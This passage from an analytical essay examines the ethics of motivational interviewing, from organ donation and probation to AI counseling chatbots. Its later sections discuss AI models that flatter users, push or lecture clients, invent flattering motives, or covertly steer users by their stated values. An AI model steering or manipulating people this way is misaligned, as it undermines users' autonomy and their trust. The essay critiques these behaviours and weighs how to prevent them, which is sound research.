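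A lot depends on whether the dead person had made a choice. If he had registered as a donor, the goal was originally his, and a counselor who reminds the family of that is speaking partly on his behalf. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges (2016), a British body, advises that when a family tries to overrule a known wish to donate, it is almost always appropriate to try to discuss their reasons. But discussing reasons differs from strategic evoking. A nurse who asks why the family objects, and listens to the whole answer, may learn that the man had changed his mind.

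Shaw and Elger (2013), two ethicists at the University of Basel, say that many refusals of organ donation rest on false beliefs, bias or misunderstanding, and they want staff to take the time to correct these. If a widow refuses because she thinks the surgeons will leave her husband's body unfit to be seen, someone should tell her what the operation involves. She can check and weigh that information without anyone selectively reflecting her words back to her.

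Strategic evoking is hardest to defend when nobody knows whether the dead person wanted to donate. It might still save lives, which is a much better reason to steer a family than a clinic's profits. But the case closely resembles two others. Miller and Rollnick forbid using MI to recruit people for research, which also benefits mainly strangers, and Miller would stay neutral with a living person who was considering donating a kidney. A defender can answer that a living donor faces surgery and a research subject may face side effects, while a dead donor can't suffer from either. The family can still suffer, though, if they later feel that someone talked them into consenting. A transplant coordinator also has a stake in the family's decision if her hospital counts her successes. Hospitals that want to use MI here should at least measure families' regret as well as their consent rate, and stop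 rewarding staff for obtaining consent.

### HIV medication and disclosure

In HIV care, the client usually has more to gain. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is daily medication that reduces an uninfected person's risk of catching the virus. Health services want people at risk to take it, and many of those people want to take it too, though some worry about side effects or what others will think. Black and Forsberg conclude that counselors may generally steer clients toward PrEP because it helps most people who take it and the wider community.

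However, they warn that if PrEP becomes common, people who don't take it may assume that others' caution protects them and stop using condoms, and PrEP doesn't prevent other infections. They therefore think that whether counselors may promote it depends partly on whether the area has public education, accessible sexual health services and help for people to keep taking the medication. A counselor has little control over any of these, which supports Black and Forsberg's view that she shouldn't have to settle the ethics alone.

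For people who already have HIV, treatment lowers the amount of virus in the body, and Black and Forsberg again approve of steering clients toward taking it regularly. But someone who takes it irregularly may develop a drug-resistant strain. They tentatively suggest that with some clients the counselor should shift the discussion from taking the medication properly to whether to take it at all. If a client firmly opposes taking it regularly, and irregular use carries a serious risk of resistance and transmission, a counselor might even be justified in steering the client off it for a while. A fixed goal can therefore suit some clients badly. A clinic that judged its counselors by how many clients stayed on medication would discourage them from raising the possibility of stopping.

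Whether a counselor may steer a client toward disclosing that he has HIV depends on who is at risk. If the client could infect a sexual partner or someone who shares his needles, Black and Forsberg hold that the counselor may always steer him toward telling that person, even if it makes his own life worse. The counselor then chooses the goal on that person's behalf. A neutral counselor would treat silence as a legitimate choice. Black and Forsberg are surely right when the risk is real. But someone whose treatment keeps the virus undetectable doesn't transmit it through sex, so their argument is weaker for his sexual partners.

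When nobody is at risk of infection, as when a client is wondering whether to tell his parents he has HIV, Black and Forsberg generally recommend decisional balance. Support from family can help people with HIV, but relatives may also reject them, and in some communities disclosure leads to violence or death. One argument for steering clients toward disclosure is that stigma might weaken if more people were open about having the virus. Black and Forsberg mention this argument but don't let it decide the matter, and they are right not to. A counselor who thinks her society should be more tolerant can campaign for that herself, and it would be unfair to get a frightened client to take the risk for her.

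### Telling the family about a coming death

Relatives also have much to gain when a dying patient tells them how ill she is. Black and Helgason cite a Swedish study of 691 men whose wives had died of cancer. Those who had felt poorly prepared were more likely to have anxiety and sleep disorders four to five years later. Another Swedish study looked at 379 women whose husbands had died of prostate cancer. Those who had known for less than a day that death was near had more anxiety two to four years afterward.

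These are associations, and families who can talk openly about death may cope better with it for other reasons. The patient's silence is also only one reason relatives are unprepared. Black and Helgason report that doctors often fail to tell patients and caregivers the prognosis, and a patient who hasn't been told can't tell her family. A hospital worried about unprepared relatives might achieve more by getting its doctors to give the prognosis sooner than by training counselors to steer patients.

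The palliative care specialist Kathryn Pollak and two colleagues object to steering dying patients at all. They argue that nobody can say objectively what a good death is for a particular person, so a clinician should help patients choose according to their own values. Black and Helgason think this goes too far, because a patient who demands every possible measure to prolong life may be asking for a death that is bad by almost any standard, and a clinician might be justified in steering the patient away from it. But they accept that many choices, such as whether to be sedated and comfortable or alert and in more pain, depend on what the patient prefers.

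They put telling the family in this second group, since an estranged daughter may have good reasons to say nothing to her parents. The relatives' later health can't easily outweigh those reasons, because medical ethics usually puts the patient first. This is part of why Black and Helgason prefer neutral counseling in principle, though they think even steering, if it is open and the patient consents, is better than leaving the conversation to chance.

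The counselor can avoid most of the difficulty more simply by using the elicit-provide-elicit sequence to share what is known about how families cope. If the patient decides to tell her sister, the counselor can offer to help her find the words. This way, the counselor presents the sister's interests as information, and the patient decides how much weight to give them.

### Clients sent by a court

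In the medical cases, the client can usually quit counseling. But a man on probation, whom a court lets live in the community under an officer's supervision, may go to prison if he quits. The court chose the goal. If he stops offending, the public benefits, and so does he if stopping keeps him out of prison.

An article on the US federal courts' website supports MI in probation, arguing that it puts officers "back in the game" of changing behavior instead of leaving them to watch. The Pennsylvania Juvenile Court Judges' Commission, in *Introduction and Overview of Implementing Motivational Interviewing in a Juvenile Probation Department*, says that court involvement may motivate young people at first, but that an internal desire to change leads to longer-term progress. This agrees with self-determination theory. An officer who uses MI for this purpose is trying to get a young person, whom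 the officer can report to the judge, to want what the judge has ordered.

Read strictly, the verdict on the psychiatric patient would rule this out, since an officer has power over the boy and is heavily invested in his behavior. But the 2002 textbook containing that verdict has contributors who worked for the Canadian and English prison services, and the 2013 edition mentions probation without objection as a setting where everyone knows the goal. Miller and Rollnick evidently don't think power and investment always exclude MI, so their rule needs a qualification.

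One possible test is whether the decision belonged to the client. The law already forbids burglary, and an officer can openly insist that a client stop. If she also helps him find his own reasons to stop, he loses no freedom he was entitled to. The psychiatric patient was entitled to refuse the pills unless a court had ordered his treatment, and the staff's power over his discharge gave them an unfair influence on that decision. By this test, an officer may steer a client away from burglary but not toward informing on a friend or giving up his right to a hearing. A condition that he never drink is more doubtful if alcohol had nothing to do with his offense.

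The problem is harder to resolve in child protection. Miller regards leaving a violent partner as a moral choice on which he would ordinarily stay neutral, although he admits to a strong urge to say "Get out!!" He also says that social workers have begun to use MI in child protection. A social worker may believe that the children are unsafe unless their mother leaves her partner, and may be able to recommend taking them away. The social worker can't be neutral about the children's safety, so she should tell the mother plainly what she will have to report, and let someone who can't recommend removal explore how the mother feels about the relationship.

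The same separation would help on probation. A counselor who tells the court only whether the client attended has less power over him than his probation officer does, and he has less reason to produce change talk for her benefit. Many departments can't afford separate counselors, but they could at least tell clients what goes into their files.

The benefit to the public is also uncertain. When asked whether much data supported using MI to reduce reoffending, Miller said no and blamed a lack of well-designed trials. MI may still work with offenders, and it may well be better than threatening them. But a court that requires people to undergo MI partly to protect the public ought to find out whether it does.

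### How institutions use the method

A counselor's employer has often decided whose goal she serves before she meets the client, because it has bought the training and decided what it is for. In *Working the Difference* (2023), the anthropologist E. Summerson Carr studied how MI spread from the treatment of drinkers to fields such as corrections and sanitation. She spent much of her research among the people who teach the method, and she titled her first chapter "American Democracy (Or, How to Direct Autonomous Subjects)".

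Carr argues that MI spreads partly because its proponents don't choose between opposites. In the University of Chicago Press's *Five Questions with E. Summerson Carr*, she says that when asked whether the method directs clients or respects their autonomy, proponents in effect say it does both. Her claim is about MI's appeal and doesn't prove that direction and autonomy are incompatible. But it helps explain why a prison service and a client-centered counselor can both adopt the method without agreeing on much, since the service can emphasize direction and the counselor can emphasize autonomy.

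Money can also influence whether an agency adopts MI. In an interview about the book, Gershon and Carr discuss what officially qualifies a treatment as "evidence-based", a label that in the United States has long been nearly synonymous with "reimbursable". Carr was surprised to learn from Miller that a single randomized trial could be enough, and that the trial only had to find an effect, even a negative one. Miller told her that the main federal registry had "a very low bar" when he applied. MI has far more evidence than that, but an agency that adopts it because insurers will pay still hasn't learned whether it works for the agency's own clients or whether those clients share the agency's goals.

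Trainers also have a financial stake. Carr says that teaching MI to doctors in China or to California's corrections system is profitable, although trainers tend to see it as passing on something good, with any income as a side effect. Many are probably sincere, but Miller and Rollnick's guideline would still call for some caution when a trainer tells a prison service that MI suits its purposes, for the same reason that it calls for caution from a clinic with beds to fill.

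Carr's other main concern is power. A professional is often a client's main route to housing or food, and Carr found that professionals in older addiction treatment used this position to make clients describe themselves as the professionals saw them. She thinks MI is an improvement and gives both people more room to work out what the problem is. But it doesn't "magically level the playing field", and she suspects that the person who feels better about the conversation may be the professional. A woman who needs a hostel bed tonight has a reason to say whatever her caseworker seems to want, however warmly the caseworker listens. The caseworker could reduce that pressure by arranging the bed first and talking about her drinking afterward.

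Counselors can't always arrange things this way, because people above them set the rules about beds and files. Miller recalls following up with trainees from one of his studies and finding that some had left their jobs. The explanation he heard was, "Having learned MI, I couldn't work there anymore." He blames workplaces whose requirements contradict the spirit of MI. Learning MI seems to have helped these trainees recognize which employers they couldn't work for, even if it doesn't settle which goals a counselor should pursue.

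## How well do AI systems practise motivational interviewing?

A chatbot's developers choose the change it will steer people toward, most often quitting smoking, and write that goal into its instructions. The chatbot can't quit over rules that conflict with the spirit of MI, as some of Miller's trainees did. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies of MI delivered by computer between 2018 and early 2025. Nine tested chatbots that followed scripted rules, and only four used a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to compose its own replies. People generally found the systems acceptable, and some liked that a machine didn't judge them, but only three studies reported a substantial change in behavior.

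Three of the 15 studies were randomized trials, all with smokers. They compared an MI chatbot with a neutral or a confrontational one. Karve and colleagues list intentions, motivation and feelings about the chatbot as the outcomes of these trials, but no measure of smoking.

### Inside a chatbot for smokers

MIBot is a counseling chatbot from the University of Toronto and a psychiatric hospital in the same city. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They began with a three-line prompt telling the model that it was a skilled MI counselor helping smokers with their ambivalence. They tested the chatbot on colleagues posing as smokers and on a second copy of GPT-4o playing a smoker, and clinicians experienced in MI reviewed the transcripts.

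The early versions talked too much, guessed how much the client smoked and raised the subject before building rapport. The team added an instruction for each fault. The final prompt tells the model not to talk more than the client and not to give advice without permission. Before planning, the model must check for more change talk and less sustain talk, then ask whether the client is willing. If the client seems hesitant or defensive, it goes back to evoking. These instructions guard against the kind of premature planning seen in the trial that Amrhein analyzed.

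Other copies of GPT-4o monitor the conversation. One, the moderator, checks each reply and rejects it if it might encourage self-harm or openly encourages the client to keep smoking. The counselor model then generates a new reply, up to five times. Another copy detects deliberate attempts to derail the conversation, and a third detects when the client wants to end it, so that the counselor can sum up and confirm that they do.

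The moderator allows a simple reflection of what a client likes about cigarettes, but MIBot's counseling is never neutral on whether people should quit. Ali and colleagues write that an MI counselor shouldn't be directive, which is right only if "directive" means giving orders. They also describe linking change to the client's values as part of MI's central strategy, but the final prompt mentions neither values nor discrepancy. For both, the model has to rely on its training and on an instruction to follow Miller and Rollnick's textbook.

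Bloom, a phone app from Stanford that encourages physical activity, divides the work into more steps (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Its chatbot first chooses a strategy for each reply, such as an open question, a reflection or advice with permission. A second prompt then has the model write a reply using that strategy. Another series of prompts determines the next topic, and the chatbot moves on only when a separate check finds the current one finished. Filters then check each reply for five kinds of harm, and the model rewrites any reply that fails. One filter catches replies that endorse guilt or a lack of self-worth as a reason to exercise, which is roughly the kind of motivation Markland and colleagues feared developing discrepancy could produce.

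### Changes in confidence and in exercise

Ali and colleagues paid 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day to talk to MIBot. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average confidence that they could quit rose from 2.8 before the conversation to 4.5 a week later. The importance they gave to quitting rose by about half a point. Their readiness to quit rose by 0.3, which could easily be chance.

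The study had no control group, so some of the rise in confidence may not be due to the chatbot. The researchers picked people mainly for their low scores, and people who score unusually low once tend to score higher the next time regardless. Paid volunteers may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Even so, about 14 percent of participants became less confident.

Confidence also rose much more than importance, which is a little odd. If the conversation had made smokers notice a conflict with something they cared about, one would expect quitting to matter more to them afterward. The result looks more like an effect of encouragement than of developing discrepancy. Ali and colleagues chose confidence as their main measure because other research links it to successful quitting. They plan a randomized trial comparing MIBot with a simpler digital program.

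In a small randomized trial of Bloom, 54 people used either the full app or a version without the language model for four weeks, while wearable devices recorded their activity. Both groups became more active, and the proportion who met the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The group with the chatbot had no clear advantage in activity, but spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

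Jörke and colleagues suggest that these changes in attitude may lead to more exercise later. But people can also enjoy a program that gives them no extra benefit, and only a longer trial could show whether they exercise more. The researchers say they did not design this trial to detect a difference in activity between the groups. The full version also wrote personal plans and reminders, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of the MI conversations.

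Longer studies are rare. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a paper on another exercise chatbot, describes the longer-term efficacy of such coaching as underexplored. Reviews are hard to interpret because the studies they cover differ so much. For example, the evidence on user engagement in *Large language models for promoting physical activity* ranges from a controlled trial that measured behavior to a study in which people rated messages that nobody had received.

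### What a fidelity score measures

Researchers know much more about fidelity, or how closely models follow the method. They usually measure it with the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code, which was designed for human counselors. Raters score each session from 1 to 5 on empathy, partnership, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk, and they also count certain behaviors. To rate as "good", a counselor has to offer at least two reflections for every question, and at least half of the reflections have to be complex, meaning they go beyond what the client said.

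Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used MITI to compare three language models with an addiction psychiatrist in Bengaluru. They had each model write its own version of what the psychiatrist said in transcripts of 34 real sessions. About 96 percent of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39 percent of the psychiatrist's, and the models offered at least 2.8 reflections per question, compared with the psychiatrist's 1.2. On a combined ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

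The team also asked two other psychiatrists to guess whether a human or a model had written the counselor's part in a set of constructed transcripts. They guessed correctly 56 percent of the time. Models had written two thirds of the transcripts, so answering "model" every time would have been correct about 67 percent of the time.

Jha and colleagues warn that the models' higher scores may be an artifact of the scoring method. A well-timed "yeah" can be more helpful than a complex reflection, but it earns no credit. The psychiatrist's typical reply was 7 words long, while the models' typical replies ranged from 27 to about 45 words. The clients' lines also came from the original sessions, so no client ever answered a model, and the transcript would have continued unchanged even if a model had completely misunderstood the client.

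Even if the test were fairer, a high score wouldn't show that clients benefit. On the MITI scale printed in *CAMI* (2025), a study of another counseling model, counselors get the top mark for softening sustain talk only if they make a "marked and consistent effort" to weaken the client's arguments for staying the same. MITI therefore partly measures how well a counselor steers the client, and a counselor who stayed carefully neutral with Elena would do badly on it. Jha and colleagues justify using fidelity scores by saying that good MI leads to change talk, which predicts improvement. But in the 2014 meta-analysis they cite, by Magill and colleagues, the amount of change talk did not predict how clients fared.

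Many developers test their counselors on simulated clients, but language models tend to be very agreeable in that role. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a deliberately confrontational counselor talk to 83 ordinary simulated smokers, whose profiles came from MIBot's conversations with real people. The smoker committed to a next step in 89 percent of the sessions, which is probably more often than real smokers would.

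The team, which includes several of MIBot's developers, then built stricter simulated clients. These clients reveal their motives and obstacles only when the counselor asks about them in a suitable way, and they end the session if the counselor keeps asking for a commitment too early. The confrontational counselor never got a commitment from them, MIBot got one in 23 percent of sessions, and a new counselor that worked through the stages of evoking got one in 99 percent. MIBot and the new counselor had much closer MITI fidelity scores, at 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5, so the scores did not reflect most of the difference in their success rates.

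The 99 percent is less impressive than it looks because the new counselor received the same signals about the client's state that controlled the simulation. MIBot's failures are more informative. It drew out 90 percent of the clients' obstacles to quitting but only 32 percent of their motives, and the conversations tended to end with more sustain talk than change talk, even though MIBot scored higher on empathy than the new counselor. This shows how a model can score well on empathy and still leave someone dwelling on why they can't change, although the strict clients may be too strict, since MIBot's real smokers had produced more change talk than sustain talk.

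### Agreeing too much and pushing too hard

When a client defends the status quo, which is called sustain talk, a counselor can go wrong by arguing or by giving in. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, tested three small, freely available models on sustain talk from transcripts of counseling demonstrations. A second model judged whether each reply kept the possible change in view and whether it respected the client's position. Between 24 and 60 percent of replies, depending on the model, pushed, lectured or gave unrequested advice, while only 3 to 8.5 percent gave in.

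This is compatible with the finding that chatbots flatter their users, because a counselor's prompt gives the model a goal to pursue, whereas someone who is just chatting about his weekend drinking hasn't asked for one. The model's behavior also depends heavily on the prompt. None of the ten models that Jha and colleagues tested confronted or lectured clients in the constructed sessions, probably because they had refined a detailed prompt for the purpose.

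Chen and colleagues then tried to make the models less pushy using direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of replies so that it becomes more likely to produce the better one. The rejected reply in each pair was confrontational. A judge model then compared the retrained models with the originals. The retrained models won only 38 to 40 percent of the comparisons on keeping the goal in view, where 50 percent would mean no change. Two of the three became more respectful of the client, but the third did not.

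In one example of what was lost, a client says he doesn't chug his beers but has five or six over a whole evening. The original model answered that this can still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about that. The retrained model said, "That's a good point," and agreed that how he drank mattered more than the total. An MI counselor might have said, "Spread over an evening, it doesn't feel like heavy drinking to you." With that reflection, the counselor would acknowledge his view without telling him he is right, and could then ask how he feels the next morning.

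Instructing one of the models to roll with resistance worked better than retraining it. The instructed model won 81 percent of the comparisons on respect and lost little or nothing on persistence. These results depend on a judge model, but when three people with counseling training scored a sample of the replies, they hardly agreed on which ones kept the goal in view. One of them gave high scores to replies that pushed. If trained people confuse persistence with pressure, a company that trains its models on people's ratings may well teach the models the same confusion.

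Counselors disagree about how much a chatbot should agree with its user. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), experts discussed sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of affirming whatever the user thinks or prefers. One said validation was needed in the situation under discussion, while another said sycophancy "doesn't challenge thinking". Several thought agreement was fine early on but had to lead to something more. MI offers a solution, since the counselor can ask a question that the client will find hard to answer comfortably and let him challenge his own thinking.

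### Does the model ask what matters?

MITI does not score whether a value came from the client or the counselor, so a model that makes up a flattering motive can earn credit for a complex reflection. This seems to be a real risk. In one of the sessions from Bengaluru, a man described his father's drinking, then said he himself had never smoked or drunk until he graduated, because he was "more into sports". The psychiatrist said, "Okay." One model called his abstinence a "very conscious choice" to be different from his father, and another described it as "a real commitment to your health and well-being."

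The man hadn't mentioned health, and he may just have liked playing football. A human counselor might make the same kind of guess, as Westra and Aviram's therapist did with "the real you", and a good guess can help someone say what he means. But the counselor needs to check the guess with the client, and in this test the man couldn't object. An agreeable simulated client wouldn't be much use as a check either. Researchers could measure the problem fairly easily by having people sort the values cards beforehand, hiding the results from the model, and counting how often its reflections name values that the person ranked low.

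Some developers tell their models to develop discrepancy. The coaching instructions in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) include it by name in a list of the five principles that Miller and Rollnick published in 1991 and later dropped. One of the five is reversed, so that the client "explores the agent's ambivalence." The larger problem is that the model is told to help the client identify "the gap" between behavior and values, which assumes there always is one. A model that follows this literally with the teenager who is content with cannabis on Saturdays will keep looking for a gap until it finds something.

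### Persuading people with facts

Language models are very good at persuasion, which MI counselors are supposed to avoid. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The humans were less persuasive even when they could choose their issues, prepare in advance and earn £1,000 bonuses.

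The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can supply in a short time. When the researchers limited an AI to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports similar results from earlier experiments. In large experiments by Hackenburg and others in 2025, the factual richness of a model's replies mattered more than personalization. The paper also mentions a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were considerably more persuasive, so the question isn't settled. But a psychological profile is different from a value that someone has just ranked first and explained in his own words.

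We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how strongly a model could influence people through MI. A persuader makes many arguments, while an MI counselor holds back her own so that the client will make them. MIBot is instructed not to talk more than the client, which would remove most of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A chatbot that lists facts about a drinker's liver may change his mind, but it isn't doing MI, even if it first mentions something he values, such as his children.

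Far less research exists on models that get people to produce the arguments themselves. Ali and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Olafsson, O'Leary and Bickmore, *Coerced change-talk with conversational agents promotes confidence in behavior change*. If coerced talk has that effect, it fits the speech account better than the values account and is hard to reconcile with Bem's view that people learn about themselves only from what they say freely. However, the outcome is again confidence, and smokers who talked with MIBot gained confidence without clearly becoming readier to quit.

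Chatbots could make it much easier to find out which account is right. A developer can tell a model never to ask about values and then check every reply, whereas a human counselor who has just heard about Joe and the missed lift can't easily ignore it. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred drinkers to a model that asks for reasons to cut down without mentioning values, one that explores values without asking for such reasons, or one that supplies the arguments itself. They would need to measure drinking some months later, and few studies of these systems have followed up on any behavior for that long.

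Developers can already switch between these kinds of influence without changing the underlying model. Zhu and colleagues ran their confrontational counselor and both MI counselors on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with different instructions.

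## When may an AI assistant steer users by appeal to their own values?

People who talk to MIBot know that its developers want smokers to quit. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for help with an email hasn't agreed to counseling. Yet the assistant may be able to draw on what that person said weeks earlier about what matters to them, and a developer can get it to use motivational interviewing by writing a few lines of instructions.

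Suppose a user named Nadia asks an assistant to help her get out of a weekend conference. She says that her daughter would miss her and that family comes first. Two months later, she asks the same assistant to write an email accepting a two-year job in Singapore. The assistant could just write the email. It could also lay out the pros and cons of going, point out what she said about family, or ask friendly questions about her daughter until she talks herself out of the job.

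### The counselor's questions, put to an assistant

A counselor who wants to steer a client can ask who chose the goal, who benefits from it, what power she holds over him, whether she could disclose her method, and whether he has the means to change. The same questions apply to an AI assistant, though they are often harder to answer.

Nadia may not know who chose the goal. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) sets out a chain of command that puts its own rules first, then the instructions of developers (businesses that build applications on its models), then those of users. OpenAI notes that users may be unaware of a developer's instructions and may not share the developer's goals. If the developer is a recruitment agency that has told the assistant to encourage people to accept jobs, Nadia could mistake a sales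 technique for friendly enthusiasm.

The profit from an assistant's questions is harder to trace than a counselor's bonus. A company that sells subscriptions or advertising may gain when people spend longer with its assistant, and many people will talk for a long time about their children. Even if nobody at the company plans it, training a model on users' ratings or return visits could reward probing questions simply because people respond to them. The trial of the Bloom exercise app suggests that time spent is a poor sign of benefit. Miller and Rollnick's rule that a personal stake makes strategic evoking less appropriate seems to apply to such a company as much as to a clinic that needs to fill its beds.

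An assistant can't keep Nadia in a hospital or report her to a judge, but it has her earlier remarks and can produce persuasive facts faster than any human. Some assistants can also act for her, for example by sending the email. If she uses the same assistant for her taxes and her daughter's homework, she may find it harder to give up than a counselor she sees once a week.

An assistant could disclose its method in one sentence, but the disclosure would be harder to check, because some of OpenAI's models reason in hidden text that users see, at most, in summary. Nadia couldn't tell why she was asked about her daughter. Researchers can investigate more easily by sending a model the same request a thousand times, with and without the remark about family, and comparing the replies, which nobody can do with a human counselor.

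Miller warned in 1983 that raising dissonance without offering a way to resolve it may do harm. A counselor who unsettles a client can check on him the following week, but an AI assistant that unsettles a user may have no further contact with them about it.

The comparison with counseling fails most clearly on consent and evidence. Martin knew he was in counseling, and he agreed to talk about his drinking before his counselor asked about dependability. He had sorted a hundred cards, ranked the top few and explained what the first one meant to him. Nadia wrote one sentence to get out of a conference, and "family comes first" is the kind of excuse that nobody argues with. She may mean it completely, but she wasn't weighing it against anything when she wrote it.

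### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists the five values that now organize the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

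Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in its model rather than give it strict rules, and accepts that this makes the model's behavior less predictable. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi describes the Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast with Anthropic's document.

In February 2025, OpenAI asked its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" while still giving critical feedback when appropriate. An MI counselor has an agenda in this sense, since she chooses her reflections to encourage a particular change.

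The 2026 Model Spec also covers slanting an answer to suit what the model has learned about a user. In one example, a user who said in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* explains that the model should give both sides' arguments unless the user explicitly asks for a partisan view. OpenAI reasons that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. By the same reasoning, an assistant shouldn't quietly make Singapore sound worse because Nadia once mentioned her family.

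OpenAI treats manipulation as a red line. Its 2025 text commits the company to not allowing anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and thezvi reports that the red lines did not change in 2026. But this passage doesn't define manipulation, which is the difficult part. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but thinks clear rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm or when individual judgment may not be reliable enough. Covert steering is a reasonable candidate for such a rule, because a model's judgment of its own influence is unreliable when the model is certain about what is good for someone.

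On autonomy, OpenAI now warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. On this view, Nadia should make the decision about Singapore herself.

Both companies write about care, which is close to concern for wellbeing. OpenAI's new value of care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Anthropic defines good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to use them. A model that cares in this way may have more reason to mention Nadia's daughter, but also more chances to be wrong about what would make Nadia's life go well. OpenAI's revision also dropped a section of its style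 guidance titled "Love humanity." thezvi thinks this was a mistake because loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Miller and Rollnick, who added compassion to the spirit of MI, would probably sympathize with that view.

Neither text guarantees much about a particular conversation. In 2025, OpenAI promised people transparency about the important rules behind its models' behavior, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged other developers to offer the same but did not require it. Nadia would have less assurance of transparency with the recruitment agency's assistant than with ChatGPT, although the red line on manipulation covers both.

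Models also break the rules. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines, and Anthropic says something similar about Claude and its constitution. When OpenAI evaluated its own models, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Older models do worse partly because OpenAI trained them before it wrote some of the rules. These figures cover everything from honesty to the quality of the work, so they don't show how often a model covertly steers someone.

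### Only where the user has asked for it

One could allow an assistant to steer a user only toward a goal that the user has set. Clubic and thezvi both describe an OpenAI example that fits this position well. A user has asked the assistant to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The assistant asks once whether they want to make an exception, and orders the cake if they do. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it doesn't ask.

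The question about the cake is a small case of developing discrepancy. It compares what the user wants tonight with a standard they chose themselves, and the user knows why the assistant is asking. The assistant doesn't have to guess at a deeper value, and the user can withdraw the goal at any time. These are strong advantages over nearly everything a counselor does with a reluctant client. OpenAI does not say that steering is acceptable only in such cases, so that limit is an extension of its example.

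When a user's goals conflict over time, OpenAI gives priority to the later instruction. According to thezvi, users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that, at least by making the earlier rule troublesome to undo. A person trying to drink less might well want this, because one polite question is easy to get past late at night. But an assistant that refused to be overruled would have a kind of control that few counselors have. A delay that the user chose beforehand, and could cancel the next morning, seems a reasonable compromise.

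The position has two drawbacks. First, it leaves out the people for whom Miller developed MI, who drink too much and haven't asked for help to stop. Someone who asks for a hangover cure every Monday would get only the cure. Second, a vague goal can permit too much. If Nadia had once said that she wanted to be a better mother, a determined assistant could claim she had authorized it to steer her on almost anything. But she stated a value and set no goal, so under this position the assistant should write the email without mentioning her family.

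A second position is that an assistant should stay deliberately neutral (in equipoise) unless it has a special reason to steer. Miller's examples support this in Nadia's case, since he would stay neutral on whether a client should change jobs or join the Peace Corps. OpenAI's 2025 instruction to default to objectivity also supports part of this position, though the company also wanted critical feedback.

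Another argument for neutrality doesn't depend on either company's rules. Counselors have different biases. One may think people should stay near their parents while another thinks everyone should live abroad once, so across many clients their biases partly cancel out. A single model that slightly favors staying will push everyone who asks in the same direction. Even a small bias in a popular assistant could therefore matter more than a strong bias in one counselor.

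Still, neutrality isn't always right. A user who asks for the quickest way home by car after six pints needs to hear that he shouldn't drive. It's also unclear what neutrality requires when someone has already decided. Nadia asked for an email, and a list of pros and cons would reopen a decision she hadn't asked to revisit. Nenkov and Gollwitzer's experiments suggest that such a list could influence her either way, depending on how firmly she has decided. Writing the email may be more neutral than giving her a balanced list.

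### Saying it once, and never evoking in secret

A third position lets the assistant mention a serious conflict with the user's stated values, once and openly. A passage from OpenAI's 2026 text, quoted by thezvi, comes close to this. On reflection, a user might regret sending an angry email, or see that a harder choice would better serve their "deeper commitments". The model can raise these considerations and help the user think them through, but it must leave the decision to the user, however confident it is about what they will eventually choose.

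The best argument for speaking up is that people overlook things, especially when excited or angry. A friend who remembered what Nadia had said about her family and kept quiet out of respect for her autonomy would seem rather cold. A single open remark gives her something to consider and leaves her free to dismiss it. OpenAI doesn't limit the model to one mention here, but a limit makes sense because repetition can make a reason feel stronger without making it better.

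OpenAI's examples also suggest how to word the remark. In one, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a person is comparing job offers. The model may use a priority the person mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. In another, which thezvi reproduces, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model finds a note about a severe peanut allergy in an old order confirmation. The good reply mentions the note and asks what to do. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to ignore the allergy or to act on it without checking with the user.

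An MI counselor could object that naming a contradiction is what made Martin defensive, and that confrontation is associated with worse outcomes. That matters if the adviser is trying to produce a change. The assistant isn't, or shouldn't be, so it hasn't failed if Nadia says she has thought about it and sends the email. A tentative remark is also much milder than "Don't you see the contradiction?"

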